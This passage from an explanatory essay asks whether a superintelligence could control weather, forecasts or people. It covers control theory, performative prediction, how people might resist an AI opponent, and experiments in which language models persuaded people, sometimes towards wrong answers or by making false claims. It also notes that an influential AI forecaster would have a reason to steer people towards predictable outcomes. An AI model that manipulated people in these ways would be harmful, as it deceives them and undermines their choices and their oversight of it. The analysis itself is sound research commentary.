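Even so, these interventions are large by engineering standards. They removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep, which over 1,000 square km amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. The simulated storm also followed the same physical rules as the controller's forecasts, and the controller had measurements every 10 km, which real forecasters lack. Sawada and colleagues say they aimed to find promising interventions and have not shown that real cyclones can be controlled.

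A superintelligence might be better at searching for the right push. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) calls it computationally impractical to optimise the time, place and size of pushes in a full model of the atmosphere. Neural networks run much faster, and *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* uses them to look for ways to change rainfall. But current networks are poor at reproducing how tiny disturbances grow, so a push that works in one of them might have no effect, or a different effect, in the real atmosphere.

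### Control needs information too

Two readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay disagreed about controlling chaotic systems. One argued that someone who knows such a system well enough can steer it with arbitrarily weak pushes. The other replied that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The examples above partly support both views. Weak pushes can be enough, but the controller must keep correcting the system and be able to predict it from one correction to the next.

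Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), calculated how much information this takes. They measured disorder by entropy, in bits. Let $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ be the most entropy a controller can remove from a system without looking at it, and $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ the amount it removes by measuring the system and then acting. If the measurement provides $I$ bits of information about the system's state, then

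$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I.$$

Each bit of measurement therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of disorder. Suppose a coin lies in a closed box and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot make heads more likely than tails. Looking provides one bit, which is enough to make sure the coin shows heads.

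Errors in estimates of the insect population double every generation, which adds one bit of uncertainty. The keeper must therefore get at least one bit of information per generation to hold the population near 0.75. In pinball, where each bounce multiplies errors by at least five, a controller would need at least $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per bounce. These minimums apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person.

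However, some actions remove disorder without any measurement. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A motor that shakes a pendulum's pivot up and down fast enough can hold the pendulum upright without a sensor. People already make much of their surroundings predictable in this way, with walls, rails and sea defences. The theorem doesn't limit how many such devices a smarter designer could invent, so a superintelligence might gain more by redesigning a system than by steering it.

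### Side effects and opponents

It can be hard to tell whether an intervention worked. Nobody can rerun a hurricane without the silver iodide, so researchers must compare many treated storms with many untreated ones, and storms vary a lot even without treatment. Policy regret is similarly hard to measure outside simulations, because the agent never sees how the world would have responded to a different strategy.

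Interventions also affect people who did not ask for them. Miyoshi and Sun hope to move extreme rain away from places it would harm, but the rain might then fall on someone else. They want legal and ethical agreements before anyone tries this. Von Neumann warned that measures in one region could change the weather a quarter of the way around the globe, and that the same knowledge would make climatic warfare possible.

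Other agents may counteract a superintelligence's attempts to change the world. A thermostat compensates for an open window without any information about who opened it or why. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader argued that people could resist a superintelligence in a similar way. Someone who checks often and corrects quickly can cancel a distant opponent's influence with much less intelligence than the opponent has. Their resistance would be even harder to overcome if they based some choices on random numbers that the opponent cannot predict or influence.

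This defence has limits. A thermostat can't keep a room warm if the window lets out more heat than the heater produces, or if someone cuts the power. The same reader noted that the defence would fail against an opponent who could reliably disable the people making the corrections. How well it works depends on which side has more force and reacts faster, as well as which is cleverer.

### When people react to forecasts

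People are part of the environment too, and they react to forecasts. Suppose a navigation app predicts a delay of $f$ minutes on a road. The longer the predicted delay, the more drivers avoid the road, so the actual delay averages $30 - 0.5f$ minutes. If the app predicts 30 minutes, the delay is 15. If it then predicts 15, the delay is 22.5. If the app keeps predicting the last delay it observed, its predictions approach 20 minutes, the only forecast that comes true.

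In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts, and *stable* if it is the best forecast of the outcomes it leads to. They proved that repeatedly updating a forecast on new data leads to a stable one if people react weakly enough to the forecasts.

If drivers react three times as strongly, the delay averages $30 - 1.5f$ and the stable forecast is 12 minutes. But an app that starts at 14 and then always forecasts the last delay will see delays of 9, 16.5 and about 5 minutes, and its errors will keep growing. Someone who knew how drivers react could announce 12 at once. So knowing how people react can help far more here than collecting more data in the same way.

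A stable forecast doesn't always have the best score. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it thinks a borrower is likely to default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Say the chance of default is $0.2 + 0.5f$, where $f$ is the bank's forecast. A forecast of 40% is stable because it leads to a 40% chance of default, and its expected Brier score is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A forecast of zero is wrong, because 20% of borrowers still default, but it has a better expected score of 0.20. The lower interest rate makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict.

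The uncertainty in this example is irreducible for an observer but not for the bank. An agent that people listen to could therefore beat other forecasters without knowing more than they do. It would also have a reason to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict, which might not be good for them.

### Can AI out-persuade people?

Persuasion is a more direct way to change what people do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They consider the self-interest condition critical because participants in many persuasion tests lose nothing by being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only said whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity willingly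 anyway.

Heninger gives a different reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control people. It might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that worked best. Chaos in the brain would defeat this method, because the copy would soon diverge from the original. AI Impacts suggests on its wiki that there may be a fairly low limit to how much people can be manipulated, and proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed.

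But a persuader may succeed by knowing which arguments work on most people, without predicting exactly what any one person will think.

The largest experiment supports this view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The version they had optimised most for persuasion shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Training the models to persuade and telling them to fill their answers with facts added much more, although the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

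These results weaken the idea that chaos in the brain would protect people from persuasion, because the models needed no detailed picture of anyone's mind. The results don't show that an AI could precisely control a particular person, which is what Heninger mainly doubts. The participants also risked nothing by changing their answers, so the experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

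AI shifted opinions about real elections less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The experiments relied on what participants said and didn't measure how they voted.

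Neither experiment compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online, some against an untrained human and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Personal information did help here, but again nobody had anything to lose.

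The experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) comes closest to testing the prediction. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people and paid quiz takers for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk each quiz taker into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was the AI, compared with 59.9% when it was a human.

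The AI, a 2024 model, had a larger lead over paid amateurs when promoting wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money. It succeeded in about 46% of those attempts, while the amateurs succeeded in about 35%.

This result counts against the claim that human persuaders are already near the limit, unless professionals are much better than the amateurs in this experiment. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about trained humans. The sums were also small, and the quiz takers thought the answers were right, so they did not knowingly act against their own interest. Persuading someone to hand over their savings, or to help with something they know is dangerous, might be much harder.

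Repeated contact might make persuasion more effective, as feedback does with attempts to influence other systems. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that if a person's mind is chaotic, a manipulator would have to keep intervening, and a nature retreat might be enough to clear the influence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, roughly 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month. If each monthly conversation moved someone 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift remained by the next one, the shift measured just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points, assuming the effects add up. A real persuader could also learn from each reply, while the person could consult someone else or stop talking to it.
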